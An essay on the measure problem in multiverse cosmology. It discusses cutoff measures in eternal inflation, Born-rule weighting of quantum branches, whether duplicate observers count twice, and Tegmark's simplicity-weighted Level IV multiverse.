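If infinitely many of the observers who share your memories will see red and infinitely many will see blue, we can't find the fraction who will see red by dividing. We could instead list the observers in some order and find what value the fraction approaches as we count more of them, but the result depends on the order. Tegmark illustrates this with the fraction of integers that are even. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the fraction approaches 50%. In alphabetical order, as a word processor would sort them, the list starts 1, 10, 100, 1000, and the fraction approaches 100%.

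That example is a little unfair, because the alphabetical list goes through powers of ten forever and never reaches 2. Guth and Vanchurin (2011) avoid this flaw in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*. They list two odd numbers, then one even number, and repeat: 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, and so on. Every integer appears exactly once, but the fraction of even numbers approaches one third. With 99 odd numbers before each even one, it would approach 1%.

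Observers raise the same difficulty. Page (2006), in *Predictions and Tests of Multiverse Theories*, supposes that each of N equal regions of spacetime contributes at least some small amount ε to the total weight of a given experience. The total is then at least Nε, which is infinite if N is. Infinite totals would do no harm if we could still compare them, since only ratios are testable, but the ratio of two infinite totals is usually ambiguous. A measure is a rule that removes the ambiguity. Many of the proposed measures are cutoffs, which count only the events in a finite region. Most of them then let the region grow without limit:

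P(A) / P(B) = the limit of N(A) / N(B)

Here N(A) and N(B) are the numbers of events of each kind inside the region.

### Why inflation makes it worse

At Level I, where the copies live in distant regions of one space, a natural way to count observers is to count those inside a sphere and then enlarge the sphere. Because the initial conditions vary randomly in the same way everywhere, the fraction settles at the same value wherever we centre the sphere, and a cube would also give that value. A region shaped to include extra people who see red would give a different answer, but we would have to know where those people were before we could draw it. Tegmark calls the problem "mild and treatable" at this level.

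He calls it severe at Level II. The space between the bubbles never stops inflating and producing new bubbles, so the number of observers grows exponentially, and it matters a lot where we put the edge of the region. Adding a metre to the radius of a very large sphere barely changes the number of people inside. But in a population that doubles every year, about half of all births so far happened in the past year, so moving the cutoff by a year for some of the population can change the fractions a lot. To apply a cutoff in time, we also have to say which events in different bubbles are simultaneous, and relativity doesn't give a unique answer. Bousso points out in *Holographic probabilities in eternal inflation* that no way of dividing eternal inflation into moments is preferred, and that the probabilities depend on which one we choose.

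Some physicists weight each kind of region by its volume, which gives more weight to regions that inflated more. Tegmark objects that twice infinity is still infinity, so there is no objective sense in which an infinite universe gets larger when it expands.

### Counting by the clock

Perhaps the simplest cutoff is the proper-time cutoff, which uses ordinary clocks. Proper time is the time a clock measures along its own path. We imagine clocks spread throughout a finite patch of space, set to zero and left to drift freely as space expands. We count every event that happens before the local clock reads some time T, and then let T go to infinity. An attractive feature is that the answer doesn't depend on the initial patch.

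The rule implies that we should find ourselves in a much younger universe than we do. Guth and Vanchurin estimate that the total volume may grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 10^-38 seconds. At that rate, bubbles that are one second younger are more numerous by a factor of about e^(10^38), however late we set the cutoff. Observers who evolve one second sooner after their own big bang may be slightly rarer within each bubble, but the far greater number of younger bubbles outweighs this. In *Making predictions in the multiverse*, Freivogel (2011) finds that living 13 billion years after the big bang is more probable than living 13.7 billion years after it, as we do, by a factor of e^(10^60).

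This is the youngness paradox. A younger universe is also hotter, and Tegmark calculated that the rule gives a probability of 10^(-10^56) to measuring a microwave background below 3 kelvin. We measure 2.7. Observers might be much rarer per unit of volume in a young, hot universe, but according to *Bubble collisions and measures of the multiverse* (2011), it is unclear how that could make up for such an enormous difference in volume. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, conclude that under the rule the typical observer would be a chance fluctuation in the early universe. They tried several modifications of the rule, and none agreed with observation.

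Someone who rejects typicality could still keep the proper-time cutoff, since a few observers measure 2.7 kelvin. But anyone who wants to use the fractions as probabilities has to give up the cutoff. Its failure shows that observations can rule out a measure, much as they rule out a physical theory.

### Counting by expansion

The scale-factor cutoff measures time by how much space has stretched. One unit passes when the space in a region stretches by a factor of e in every direction. Measured this way, every expanding region grows at the same rate, so the fastest-inflating regions no longer dominate the count. The number of observers still grows by a factor of nearly e³, or about 20, per unit, but in our part of the universe a unit currently takes about 14 billion years. Repeating Freivogel's comparison with this rule favours the earlier date by a factor of only about 1.2.

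*Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure* (2008) finds that the rule also gives a good fit to the observed cosmological constant, the energy of empty space that makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. It reports that the results hardly depend on how the universe began and that the rule doesn't strongly favour regions with more inflation, a bias that caused trouble for some earlier measures. The main difficulty is that the clocks don't work where space isn't expanding, for instance inside the clumps of dark matter that surround galaxies, including the one we live in. The ways of extending the definition to cover these regions are somewhat improvised.

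### Counting what one observer could see

Under the causal patch cutoff, we follow one path through spacetime to its end, like the path of a single freely drifting observer who never dies, and count only the events inside its causal patch. *Global-Local Duality in Eternal Inflation* (2009) defines this patch as all the events from which a signal could reach some point on the path. The number of events is normally finite, because the accelerating expansion carries everything else out of reach. To get probabilities, we average the counts over the possible initial conditions and histories.

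The idea comes from the physics of black holes. Describing the inside and outside of a black hole together leads to paradoxes, and Bousso argues that these disappear if we describe only what one observer could measure. Distant parts of an inflating universe are similarly cut off from one another, so perhaps the infinities come from describing them all together.

This rule gives an explanation for the size of the cosmological constant. Suppose large values are much more common than small ones across the multiverse. A larger constant makes the expansion start to accelerate sooner, and from then on matter leaves the patch exponentially fast. If this happens long before observers evolve, the patch will contain almost no observers to count. The most likely value is therefore one that starts the acceleration at about the time observers exist. This fits our universe quite well, since it is 14 billion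 years old and its expansion began to accelerate about 5 billion years ago.

A patch may still contain infinitely many observations, because its path can enter a bubble where the cosmological constant is zero and continue forever. Bousso's original proposal excludes such paths. The rule's results also depend on the initial conditions, unlike those of the other two rules. Finally, the black hole argument may be wrong. *Critical Reviews of Causal Patch Measure over the Multiverse* (2009) describes counterexamples, including some with electrically charged black holes, in which one observer could see the same information twice.

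*Complementarity in the Multiverse* (2009) notes that the causal patch gives the same relative probabilities as a cutoff applied to the whole multiverse, using a time variable based on how much of the future each event can influence. Because the two rules look completely different, their equivalence makes the causal patch seem less arbitrary, although both can still be wrong.

### Will time end?

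Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010), in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end*, noticed that all these cutoffs fall partway through some observers' lives. Suppose every observer has a watch and sees it show one o'clock and later two o'clock. Wherever we put the cutoff, some observers will see one o'clock before it and two o'clock after it. If we calculate probabilities only from what observers see before the cutoff, then someone who has just seen one o'clock has a real chance of never seeing two. Bousso and colleagues conclude that time could end for that person before two o'clock.

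You might expect this chance to disappear as we move the cutoff later and later, but it doesn't. If observers live for a time Δt, then those who have died before the cutoff are exactly those whose births came more than Δt before it. Since births increase exponentially, the people who are still alive at the cutoff always make up the same fraction of everyone who has ever lived. With scale-factor time, that fraction is about

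1 − e^(−3Δt)

For us, the scale-factor rule gives an average of 5 billion years before time ends and a 50% chance that it ends within 3.3 billion years, which is roughly how long space currently takes to double in volume. The causal patch gives an average of 5.3 billion years and a 50% chance that time ends within 3.7 billion. Under the proper-time rule, time would almost certainly end within the next second, which is another form of the youngness paradox.

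An obvious objection is that the cutoff is only a calculating device, so it can't cause anyone's death. Bousso and colleagues answer by comparing two growing civilizations. In one, births stop on a certain date, but everyone already alive lives to see two o'clock. In the other, a comet kills everyone on that date. A survey taken earlier would give the same result in both, with some people having seen one o'clock but not yet two. To know whether these people will see two o'clock, we have to look at the whole population. But in an infinite multiverse, the whole population has no definite fractions until we impose a cutoff. They therefore argue that the cutoff defines the population rather than sampling it.

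"Eternal Inflation Predicts That Time Will End" leaves open whether time will in fact end, but argues that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up eternal inflation, the use of relative frequencies as probabilities, or purely geometric cutoffs. Purely geometric cutoffs seem the easiest to give up. A cutoff shaped to include each person's whole life would avoid the problem, but it would have to refer to people and other objects, and nobody knows whether a precise rule could do this.

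### The sleepers

Bousso and colleagues also argue that an end of time would solve a puzzle that Guth and Vanchurin described to them. In Guth and Vanchurin's version, an experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide which of two subjects will sleep for a minute and which for an hour. Neither subject knows the result. When a subject wakes up, how confident should he be that he slept for only a minute?

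Suppose a fair coin decides which of two people sleeps for a minute and which for an hour. Both will wake up, so the probability of having had the short sleep seems to be 50%. Counting only those who wake before a cutoff gives a different answer if people all over the multiverse are doing this experiment and the number of experiments grows by a factor of Z every 59 minutes. Say Z is 4. If 400 experiments began at least a minute before the cutoff, only 100 of them began at least an hour before it. The count therefore includes 400 people waking from a short sleep and 100 from a long one, so the probability of having had a short sleep is 400/500, or 80%. In general it is Z/(Z + 1), and moving the cutoff later doesn't change it.

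If the subject goes back to sleep without learning the answer and the experimenter wakes him just over an hour after the toss, his credence should return to 50%, because equal numbers of both kinds of subject have reached this stage before the cutoff.

This makes sense if time can end. Of the 400 people who began a long sleep, 300 never woke up because time ended first. Someone who wakes up learns that time hasn't ended yet, which is more likely if he slept for only a minute. Bousso and colleagues point out that if every sleeper eventually wakes, someone learns nothing new by waking up. It's then hard to see why his credence should change.

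Guth and Vanchurin reply that this reasoning works only for finite groups. Suppose the experimenter writes a report for each subject and sends it when that subject wakes. Reports about short and long sleepers alternate in the order they are written, but when they are listed in the order they are sent, there might be two about short sleepers for every one about a long sleeper, as in the list of integers with two odd numbers for every even one. Both lists contain every report, but the fractions differ. The probabilities before and after the sleep can therefore differ even if the multiverse goes on forever and everyone wakes up.

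Guth and Vanchurin make a similar reply to the claim that a constant fraction of people reach the cutoff. If we count the integers up to N, about half of them are too large to double without going past N, however large N is. But every integer can still be doubled. A rule for getting from each integer to the next generates the integers, and they think the laws of physics generate the multiverse in the same way, before anyone chooses a cutoff.

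This shows that the cutoff probabilities are consistent without an end of time, but not that anyone should adopt them. One of Guth and Vanchurin's own bets makes them look unattractive. A subject offers to pay the experimenter $1 if he is the short sleeper, provided that she pays him $Z if he is the long one. They settle when he wakes up. Across all the payments made before the cutoff, both sides break even. But the experimenter is awake the whole time and knows that the coin is fair. If Z is 4, she has a 50% chance of winning $1 and a 50% chance of losing $4, so her expected loss is $1.50. The bet looks fair under the cutoff only because short sleepers settle earlier, so more of their payments fall before it.

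*Lectures on Naturalness, String Landscape and Multiverse* (2020) treats the sleepers as an argument against every measure based on a geometric cutoff. That seems only partly reasonable to me, since any other measure also needs a way to compare infinite groups.

The case for 50% also depends on an order of counting, because it groups the sleepers by experiment, with one short and one long sleeper in each. This grouping is natural when the experiment supplies the pairs, but nothing pairs observers in bubbles with different laws of physics. The practical effect is also tiny under the scale-factor rule, where an hour of expansion makes Z differ from 1 by only about two parts in 10^14.

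Physicists have not agreed on a measure. *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* (2013) contrasts two statements. Guth and Vanchurin said that, as far as they knew, nobody had the right answer, and a year later Nomura announced that "The measure problem in eternal inflation is solved". Janssen still described the problem as unsolved in 2026. The choice of measure also affects ordinary research. In *Eternal inflation near inflection points*, Tomberg and Dimopoulos (2025) studied a popular kind of model in which inflation produces small black holes. They found that the example models they tested also inflate eternally, and that most of the resulting volume is in "baby universes" much less uniform than ours. Observations rule these models out if we weight regions by volume, but a different weighting could change that result.

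### Branches with unequal weights

Quantum mechanics, unlike eternal inflation, comes with weights that work. Suppose an experiment has a 90% chance of giving "up" according to the Born rule, and a physicist repeats it 100 times. If every run splits the world in two, there are 2^100 branches, and in more than 99% of them "up" has occurred between 35 and 65 times. Real physicists get "up" about 90 times. To predict this, we have to weight each branch by its squared amplitude, which is the product of a factor of 0.9 for every "up" and a factor of 0.1 for every "down". Nearly all the weight then belongs to branches with about 90 ups, although these are a tiny fraction of the total.

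Counting more carefully wouldn't help either, because the number of branches isn't well defined. Wallace adds that even the ratios between different kinds of branch can change substantially when finer detail is included.

To argue that an observer's credence should follow the squared amplitudes, Sebens and Carroll consider the moment after a measurement when you haven't yet looked at the result. There is a copy of you in each branch, and you don't know which one you are. Their main assumption is that your credence about a result should depend only on the physical state of you and the system you are wondering about, not on what happens elsewhere.

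Suppose that a particle's spin is up in one branch and down in the other, with equal amplitudes. Somewhere else, a screen shows a heart in the "up" branch and a diamond in the "down" branch. Now compare this with a second arrangement, in which the two symbols are the other way round. If we consider only you and the particle, the two arrangements are the same, so your credence in "up" must be the same in both. If we consider only you and the screen, they are also the same, so your credence in "heart" must be the same in both. But the heart goes with "up" in the first arrangement and with "down" in the second. Therefore

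P(up, first) = P(heart, first) = P(heart, second) = P(down, second) = P(down, first)

and each result must have a probability of 1/2.

Now suppose the amplitudes are unequal, with a squared amplitude of 1/3 for "up" and 2/3 for "down", and some distant event splits the "down" branch into two equal parts. There are now three branches with equal amplitudes, and the same argument gives each a credence of 1/3, so "down" gets 2/3. Since the split happened elsewhere, it can't have changed your credence in "down", which must have been 2/3 before the split too, in agreement with the Born rule.

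Someone who counts branches would have said 1/2 before the distant split and 2/3 after it, so the argument depends mainly on the assumption that distant events can be ignored. That assumption is less harmless than it sounds, because the distant split also doubles the number of copies of you who will see "down". When Dr. Evil's enemies make more duplicates of him, he should change his credences according to the indifference principle. Sebens and Carroll need a reason to treat quantum copies differently, and the natural one is that a quantum split divides an existing amplitude instead of adding a new person. That reason is plausible, but it comes close to assuming that amplitude is what matters.

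Adlam and Barandes reject every derivation of this kind because, as with their marble jar, nothing selects one branch as yours. They also reject avoiding a derivation by adding the Born rule to many-worlds as a basic law. They argue that branches are by-products of the theory's real laws, so this would be like deriving tables from chemistry and then decreeing that all tables are yellow. Nor do they accept relying on the rule's past success instead of a derivation. In many-worlds, almost any pattern of results occurs in some branch, including patterns that follow the Born rule until today and then deviate from it. We can't dismiss those branches as improbable without already having a notion of probability.

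Wallace answers that philosophers don't agree on what objective probability is in other theories either. Some identify it with frequencies and others with symmetries, and some treat it as a basic feature of the world. He thinks that if quantum mechanics is right, we have discovered that objective probabilities are squared amplitudes, or at least depend on them. He would rather revise philosophical assumptions than abandon a successful theory because of them. As of 2026, the two sides agree on which numbers to use but not on whether many-worlds can justify them. Someone who accepts many-worlds can put the squared amplitudes into Tegmark's formula as branching factors, but should acknowledge that dispute.

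### Copies within a branch

From 2008 onwards, Page argued that the Born rule fails to give the probabilities of observations when a universe is large enough to contain copies of the observer. Suppose there are two branches, each with a squared amplitude of 1/2. The first contains one copy of you, who sees red. The second contains four copies, one of whom sees red and three of whom see blue. The Born rule gives a probability of 1 that someone sees red and 1/2 that someone sees blue. These add up to more than 1, which violates Page's normalization principle.

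There are several ways to fix this:

| Rule | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Scale the two Born probabilities so that they add up to 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Find the fraction in each branch, then average the branches by squared amplitude | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| Give every observer the squared amplitude of their branch, then scale | 2/5 | 3/5 |

All three agree with the ordinary Born rule if each branch contains exactly one observer, so laboratory experiments analysed that way can't distinguish between them. The second and third differ over whether a branch should get more weight for having more observers, which is the same disagreement as the one about SIA. In his 2006 paper, Page proposed that the laws of nature include a separate mathematical rule, an "awareness operator", for the weight of each conscious perception. Nobody knows what these operators are, but the proposal makes clear that the quantum state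 alone doesn't supply the weights.

Aguirre and Tegmark replied in 2010, in *Born in an Infinite Universe*, that copies make the Born rule unnecessary. In an infinite space with random initial conditions, infinitely many identical laboratories do the same experiment. Suppose that the Born probability of "up" is p, and consider the quantum state of N of these laboratories together. It contains a branch for every possible list of results. The total squared amplitude of the branches in which the fraction of ups differs from p by more than ε is at most

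2e^(−2ε²N)

With 1,000 laboratories and an ε of 0.1, this is about four in a billion, and it goes to zero as N increases. In the limit, the only branches left are those in which the fraction of ups is exactly p. These branches differ only in which laboratories get which result, so an observer couldn't tell one from another. On this view, quantum uncertainty is just uncertainty about where you are in space, and the probability of "up" is the fraction of your copies who see it.

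This connects Level III with Level I elegantly, and it would give Tegmark's fractions a physical basis. But for any finite number of laboratories, the branches with the wrong fractions still exist, and they far outnumber the others if p is 90%. We can ignore them only if a small squared amplitude means they don't matter, which is very close to what the Born rule says. In the infinite limit their total squared amplitude is exactly zero, so Aguirre and Tegmark discard them. But every single list of results also has zero squared amplitude, so a critic can ask why zero amplitude should mean zero importance. The fraction of ups among infinitely many laboratories also depends on the order in which we count them, although here we can use growing spheres.

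### Whether duplicates count twice

So far, we have assumed that two observers with exactly the same experience count as two. In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), Bostrom considers whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or only one. He defends the first view, which he calls Duplication, over the second, which he calls Unification.

One of his arguments against Unification, the view that identical experiences count only once, is ethical. In a large enough universe, every possible experience already occurs somewhere. If Unification were true, torturing someone would not add to the suffering in the world, because a copy elsewhere would already be having the same experience. Few people would accept this, so adopting Unification would mean giving up a widely held moral belief. This doesn't prove that there are two experiences, since the way we count them might matter for ethics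 even if there is only one.

Tegmark's argument also depends on Duplication, or at least on counting observers instead of kinds of experience. Of the 100 copies, 43 will see red and 57 will see blue. If their experiences are otherwise identical and we count identical experiences once, there is one experience beforehand and two afterwards, one of red and one of blue. The fraction that are of red is 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 if 99 copies saw red. Unification could remove the infinities, though. If a finite brain can have only finitely many different experiences, we could count them without a cutoff. But we would then have to give every possible continuation of your present experience the same weight, including those in which the room suddenly turns into something else. Disorderly continuations vastly outnumber orderly ones, so we would make terrible predictions.

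Bostrom also argues that the number of identical experiences needn't be a whole number. In his example, a computer runs a conscious mind, and we gradually split every wire and component in two lengthwise until we have two separate computers running the same program. If there is one experience at the start and two at the end, it seems arbitrary to say that the second appears at some exact moment. Bostrom concludes that there can be, for example, one and a half experiences of the same kind. If so, even a finite group of observers would need weights, because counting them would not tell us how much experience there was.

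Tegmark raises a different difficulty about duplicates by comparing two universes. One is finite and its opposite sides join up, so you could in principle look into the distance and see the back of your own head. The other is infinite and repeats that same finite region in every direction, so you would see the back of a copy's head instead. Nothing you could observe would distinguish the two. But the finite universe contains one of you and the infinite one contains infinitely many, so if we weight universes by their number of observers, the finite one gets no weight. Tegmark asks why its smaller volume should count against it.

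He says the two universes are equivalent even from the bird's perspective. This seems wrong by his own standard, because they don't match element for element. Each point in the finite universe corresponds to infinitely many points in the other. Someone who accepts Duplication can therefore say that the repeating universe really contains more people, but they would then have an infinitely strong preference between two theories that no observation could distinguish.

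The regions of an ordinary infinite space also repeat eventually, though in a random order, and Tegmark asks whether endless space should get more weight than a finite region as wide as the distance to the first repeat. The answer often doesn't affect predictions about what you will see next. In the looped universe and the repeating one, everyone with your memories goes on to see the same things in the same proportions, so the weights matter only when you compare one of these universes with a universe where the proportions are different.

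## The first prediction: our laws are generic

Tegmark's first prediction is that our structure is the most generic one consistent with our observations. In practice, this is a prediction about the laws of physics.

The prediction only makes sense at Level IV, where structures with different equations all exist. Distant regions of space, inflationary bubbles and quantum branches can all belong to a single structure. A physicist who believes only in these may be unsure of the fundamental equations, but she doesn't think of the rival equations as describing other places where she might be. The constants of nature can still vary from bubble to bubble, but comparing bubbles requires a measure within one spacetime, which was the problem in the last section. At Level IV, the final equations of physics, which Tegmark compares to a "multiversal telephone number", would specify where we are among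 the structures.

To use the prediction in a search for laws, we would list the candidate structures, remove those that contain no observers or contradict what we have seen, and give each remaining structure its weight. If these structures implied different results for an experiment, the weights would give each result a probability. Physicists already treat the numbers in their equations this way. They know the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, only to within a small error, so they allow for a range of values. Tegmark extends this approach to the equations themselves. In its case for Level IV, *On Math, Matter and Mind*, a debate between Tegmark and the physicists Piet Hut and Mark Alford, argues that if all structures are equally real, we have no reason to prefer those that resemble familiar classical physics, or to reject any for being "too crazy".

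The hard part is working out how a structure would look to an observer inside it. Tegmark imagines a genie who visits Newton just before his death, writes down Einstein's equations of gravity and fully explains the notation. Newton might still not have seen that they generalize his own theory. Similarly, a physicist could mistakenly cross the right structure off her list.

### Symmetry by default

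As far as we can tell, the laws of physics are the same everywhere, at all times and in every direction. Tegmark thinks we should expect this of a generic structure. In 1997 he argued that the elements of a set are "born equal", and that we need extra axioms (the assumptions that define a structure) to tell them apart. For example, a three-dimensional vector space looks the same in every direction because its definition doesn't include a preferred one, and we would have to add an axiom to get one.

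Ten years later, Tegmark showed how symmetry could narrow the search. A vector space has an origin, a special point with no apparent counterpart in physical space. If we keep only the distances between points, the origin disappears and all points become equivalent. But these distances are ordinary numbers, and the number 1 is special among them, while physical space doesn't seem to have a special unit of length. Tegmark removed the unit too, which leaves a space that we can rotate, shift or rescale without changing any of its relations.

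This is a good way to reject candidates, but only the first step, removing the origin, supports the idea that symmetry needs no extra specification. It shortens Tegmark's definition from five relations to three. Removing the unit of length brings the definition back to five relations and adds a third set of elements, so in this case the more symmetrical structure takes longer to define. A manifold, the kind of curved space used in general relativity, has no preferred coordinates. Tegmark gave this as an example of symmetry in 1997, but in 2007 he described it as a freedom in our notation, like the choice between writing "4" and "IV".

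Whether symmetry is common also depends on how we count. A ring of seven beads, each black or white, has 2^7 = 128 possible patterns. Only two of them, all black and all white, are rotationally symmetric, meaning that they look the same after a partial turn of the ring. Symmetry is therefore rare if every pattern counts equally. But these two patterns are also the easiest to describe, so symmetry can be common if patterns with short descriptions get more weight.

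Even if symmetrical structures are rare, they may be the only ones with observers. Tegmark credits this point to the physicist Eugene Wigner. It would be hard to make sense of a world where an experiment's result depended on where and when you did it. This could explain why we find some order, but perhaps not why our laws also seem to hold in distant galaxies and inside particle colliders, where a few irregularities would probably do us no harm.

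### Most descriptions are long

Suppose we describe every structure with a string of bits (zeros and ones), and give equal weight to all strings of up to 20 bits. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 strings of exactly 20 bits and 1,048,574 shorter ones, so about half have the full 20 bits. Only about one in a thousand has ten bits or fewer. If we raise the limit to a million bits, about half the strings will have a million bits, so whatever limit we choose, the typical structure is about as complicated as it allows.

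We can't avoid this by removing the limit. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has pointed out that we can't give infinitely many structures the same probability unless that probability is zero, because any larger probability would make the total infinite.

Alexander Vilenkin raises this objection in his book *Many Worlds in One* (2006). He argues that the number of structures increases with complexity, so typical ones should be "horrendously large and cumbersome". The theories that describe our world are simple and beautiful by comparison.

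Tegmark could reply that the prediction covers only structures that fit our observations, which rule out most of the cumbersome ones. But they don't rule out structures that are cumbersome in ways we haven't noticed. Suppose the first ten bits of a 20-bit description determine everything we have checked so far, and the last ten determine everything else. There are 1,024 ways to fill in the last ten bits, and perhaps only one of them makes the laws we know hold without exception. With equal weights, we should be 99.9% confident that there are exceptions we haven't found. (The next section covers what this would mean for our future.)

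Equal weighting of structures therefore seems to give the wrong answer. This problem applies to the 1997 paper because Tegmark describes his method there as giving equal weight to all the structures that fit.

### Giving short descriptions more weight

In 2003, Tegmark discussed a different weighting, which gives each structure a weight of 2^(-n), where n is the length in bits of the shortest string that specifies it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 100-bit structure gets 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit one. The weight equals the probability that n fair coin tosses, one for each bit, spell out the structure's string.

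This doesn't quite work if every string counts as a description. There are 2^n strings of length n, so the weights at each length add up to 1, and the total over all lengths is infinite. The coin tosses also become ambiguous, because if both "1" and "10" are descriptions, a sequence that starts with 10 matches both.

A prefix-free code, in which no description is the beginning of another, solves both problems. For example, the descriptions 0, 10, 110 and 111 are prefix-free, and their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. Tegmark pictures the weights as shares of the line from 0 to 1. The share for 10 is all the numbers whose binary digits begin with 10, the quarter of the line from 0.5 to 0.75. These shares never overlap, so the weights can't add up to more than 1, even if there are infinitely many descriptions.

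We can make any set of descriptions prefix-free by stating the length first. We write a 1 for every bit in the description, then a 0, then the description itself. For example, 101 becomes 1110101. The reader counts three 1s before the first 0 and knows that three more bits will follow.

With weights like these, very long descriptions can't dominate, because their combined weight must eventually shrink towards zero. Tegmark concludes that we should probably expect to live in one of the simplest structures that are complex enough to contain observers. Once we also account for our observations, the first prediction becomes a version of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data. This agrees with how physicists already choose theories. It also gives "generic" a quite different meaning, since with equal weights the generic structure was about as complicated as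 possible.

Tegmark's formula depends on the number of observers in a structure as well as the structure's weight. Suppose the 110-bit structure has 2,000 times as many observers with your memories as the 100-bit one. Its weight is 1,024 times smaller, but by the formula you are about twice as likely to be in it. If both structures contain infinitely many such observers, we also need a measure within each structure before we can compare them.

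### Why a multiverse can be simpler than a universe

A weighting by simplicity favours structures that contain many universes. Tegmark explains this with whole numbers. A typical 100-digit number takes about 330 bits to write down, but a very short program can list all the whole numbers. Similarly, a few equations may specify every possible history, while picking out one of them would take a vast amount of further information.

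Tegmark suggests that a complete description of our observable universe might take 10^100 bits. A structure containing only this universe might then have a weight of about 2^(-10^100). He estimates that a Level I multiverse with every possible starting arrangement might take only about 1,000 bits, most of them for the 32 numbers in our present theories of particles and cosmology. Its weight would be about 2^(-1,000), which is far larger.

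This comparison depends on how we treat other observers. Tegmark's formula doesn't penalize the multiverse for containing countless people who see different skies. Under the self-sampling assumption with a wide reference class, we would multiply each structure's weight by the fraction of its observers who have our data. In the multiverse, that fraction could be roughly as small as the single universe's weight, which would mostly cancel the multiverse's advantage.

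### Programs instead of structures

Schmidhuber made a related proposal in 1997, that the things that exist are computations. According to Tegmark, Schmidhuber's hypothesis is that all programs that eventually halt, and certain programs that never do, correspond to physical realities. Schmidhuber also favours giving shorter programs more weight.

*Why Occam's Razor* shows that the two proposals are closely related. We can write the axioms of a mathematical structure as a string of bits, and its rules of logic as a program that lists every theorem that follows from the axioms. This matches each of Tegmark's structures with one of Schmidhuber's programs. The collection of all programs is also a mathematical structure, so it belongs to Tegmark's collection.

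They still differ on what the computation does. If a universe is a running program, it's natural to think the program produces history step by step. Tegmark thinks a computation only has to define the relations in a structure, including those between earlier and later events. He thinks a full description of our universe and its quantum branches might fit on a memory stick, and he finds it absurd that their existence should depend on whether anyone has made the stick.

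### Who chooses the code?

The length of a description depends on the language we write it in. Tegmark has a code for mathematical structures, in which the two-element structure from the first section is 11220000110. Someone else could design a code in which 0 stands for our universe and every other description begins with 1. Our universe would then have a weight of 1/2, however complicated it was.

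We could exclude such tricks by requiring a general-purpose programming language. A program in one of these languages will run in any other if we add a translator, so changing the language lengthens a description by at most the length of the translator. That is a small change to a very long description, but it can have a large effect on weights. With a translator of 1,000 bits, the relative weights of two structures could change by a factor of 2^1,000. Even our simple method of stating the length first turns descriptions of 100 and 110 bits into descriptions of 201 and 221 bits, which increases the ratio of their weights from about a thousand to about a million. Tegmark regards this dependence on the choice of code as a major concern and says that there is no obvious candidate for the right one.

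Vilenkin asks "Who determines the weights?" and suspects that they are an additional mathematical structure, although the collection was supposed to include all such structures already. The weights are especially awkward for Level IV because the main reason for believing in it was to avoid having to explain why only some structures are real, which *The non-unique Universe* (2009) calls a problem of contingency. Choosing weights raises the same problem. According to Reducing Suffering's *why does physics exist*, we would have to ask "Why that measure and not a different one?"

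Someone who treats the weights as degrees of belief can answer that we choose them ourselves, as we choose any other prior. But weights chosen this way can't explain why our laws are simple, because we put the preference for simplicity in by hand. *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) notes that writers on this subject usually treat the weights as more like the objective probabilities of quantum mechanics, which are supposed to describe reality and not just our ignorance. Weights of that kind could explain why our laws are simple, but they would have to be a feature of the world, and Tegmark's theory, which is supposed to have no adjustable parameters, doesn't specify them.

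### Only what a computer could define

In 2007, Tegmark proposed a restriction that might help, the computable universe hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a computer could work out the relations of the structure we live in exactly, in a finite number of steps. "Is n a prime number?" is such a relation, because a simple program can always answer it and stop. Tegmark contrasts it with "Is there a pair of primes larger than n that differ by two?" A program can search for such a pair, but if none exists it will search forever. In 2007 nobody knew of a program guaranteed to answer this for every n. Mathematicians have proved that for some other questions no such program can exist.

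Tegmark was partly responding to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that we can neither prove nor disprove from them. He worried that a universe containing such statements might be undefined in some way. This problem doesn't arise if every relation is computable.

The hypothesis also makes the collection of structures much smaller. Each computable structure can be specified by a finite string of bits, which we can read as a whole number, so there are only countably many and we could in principle number them in a list. Each also has a shortest description of finite length, so weights like 2^(-n) apply to every structure. The whole collection has infinitely many basic relations, so it isn't a computable structure and can't contain itself, which avoids the paradoxes that self-containment would invite.

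Tegmark also speculates that the hypothesis could help explain why our laws are simple, because it limits how complex a structure can be. That seems doubtful, since a computable structure's description must be finite but can have any finite length. Vilenkin's objection still applies unless we also give less weight to structures with long descriptions.

The main problem with the rule is that nearly all successful physics breaks it. Physicists use real numbers for positions, field strengths and quantum amplitudes, and a typical real number has infinitely many digits with no pattern. A computer can't read such a number in full or calculate with it exactly.

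Tegmark suggests two ways around this. We could use only algebraic numbers, which are the solutions of equations like x² = 2 that are built from whole numbers. A computer can add, multiply and compare these exactly. But π isn't one of them, and the corresponding functions don't include all the ones we need to solve the equations of classical physics. The other option is that nature looks continuous but isn't at the smallest scale, just as water looks continuous although it consists of molecules. Tegmark points out that nobody has measured anything to more than about 15 digits, and that no experiment depends on whether a true continuum exists. This keeps the hypothesis possible, but it isn't evidence for it.

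If the hypothesis is right, a constant of nature such as the fine-structure constant must either follow from a finite amount of information or take different values in different universes, because a structure with a finite description can't have a patternless infinite decimal built into it. If the constant varies, its digits help specify which universe we are in.

Duplicates are also a problem, because two programs can define the same structure and there may be no general method for telling whether they do. This matters if a structure gets more weight for having more descriptions. Tegmark notes that it wouldn't be a problem if only finite structures existed, since a computer can always check whether two of those are the same.

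Finally, the hypothesis seems to give some structures a special status after all. Tegmark guesses that the excluded structures were never properly defined, so the hypothesis excludes nothing. Many mathematicians would disagree, since they regard the real numbers as well defined.

### Does anything go?

A common complaint about Level IV is that if every imaginable universe exists, the theory predicts nothing. In one version Tegmark describes, some universe must contain an omnipotent God, who could insert himself into all the others, including ours.

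Tegmark replies that we can imagine many things that are not mathematical structures. Without the words' associations, the sentence "God created Adam and Eve" describes only a set of three elements in which the first has a certain relation to the other two, and nothing in this structure is omnipotent. Even purely mathematical ideas can fail to describe a structure. A field is a set with two operations that work like addition and multiplication, and Tegmark mentions attempts to extend the idea to "triple fields", which have four linked operations. No finite triple fields exist, because the requirements contradict one another.

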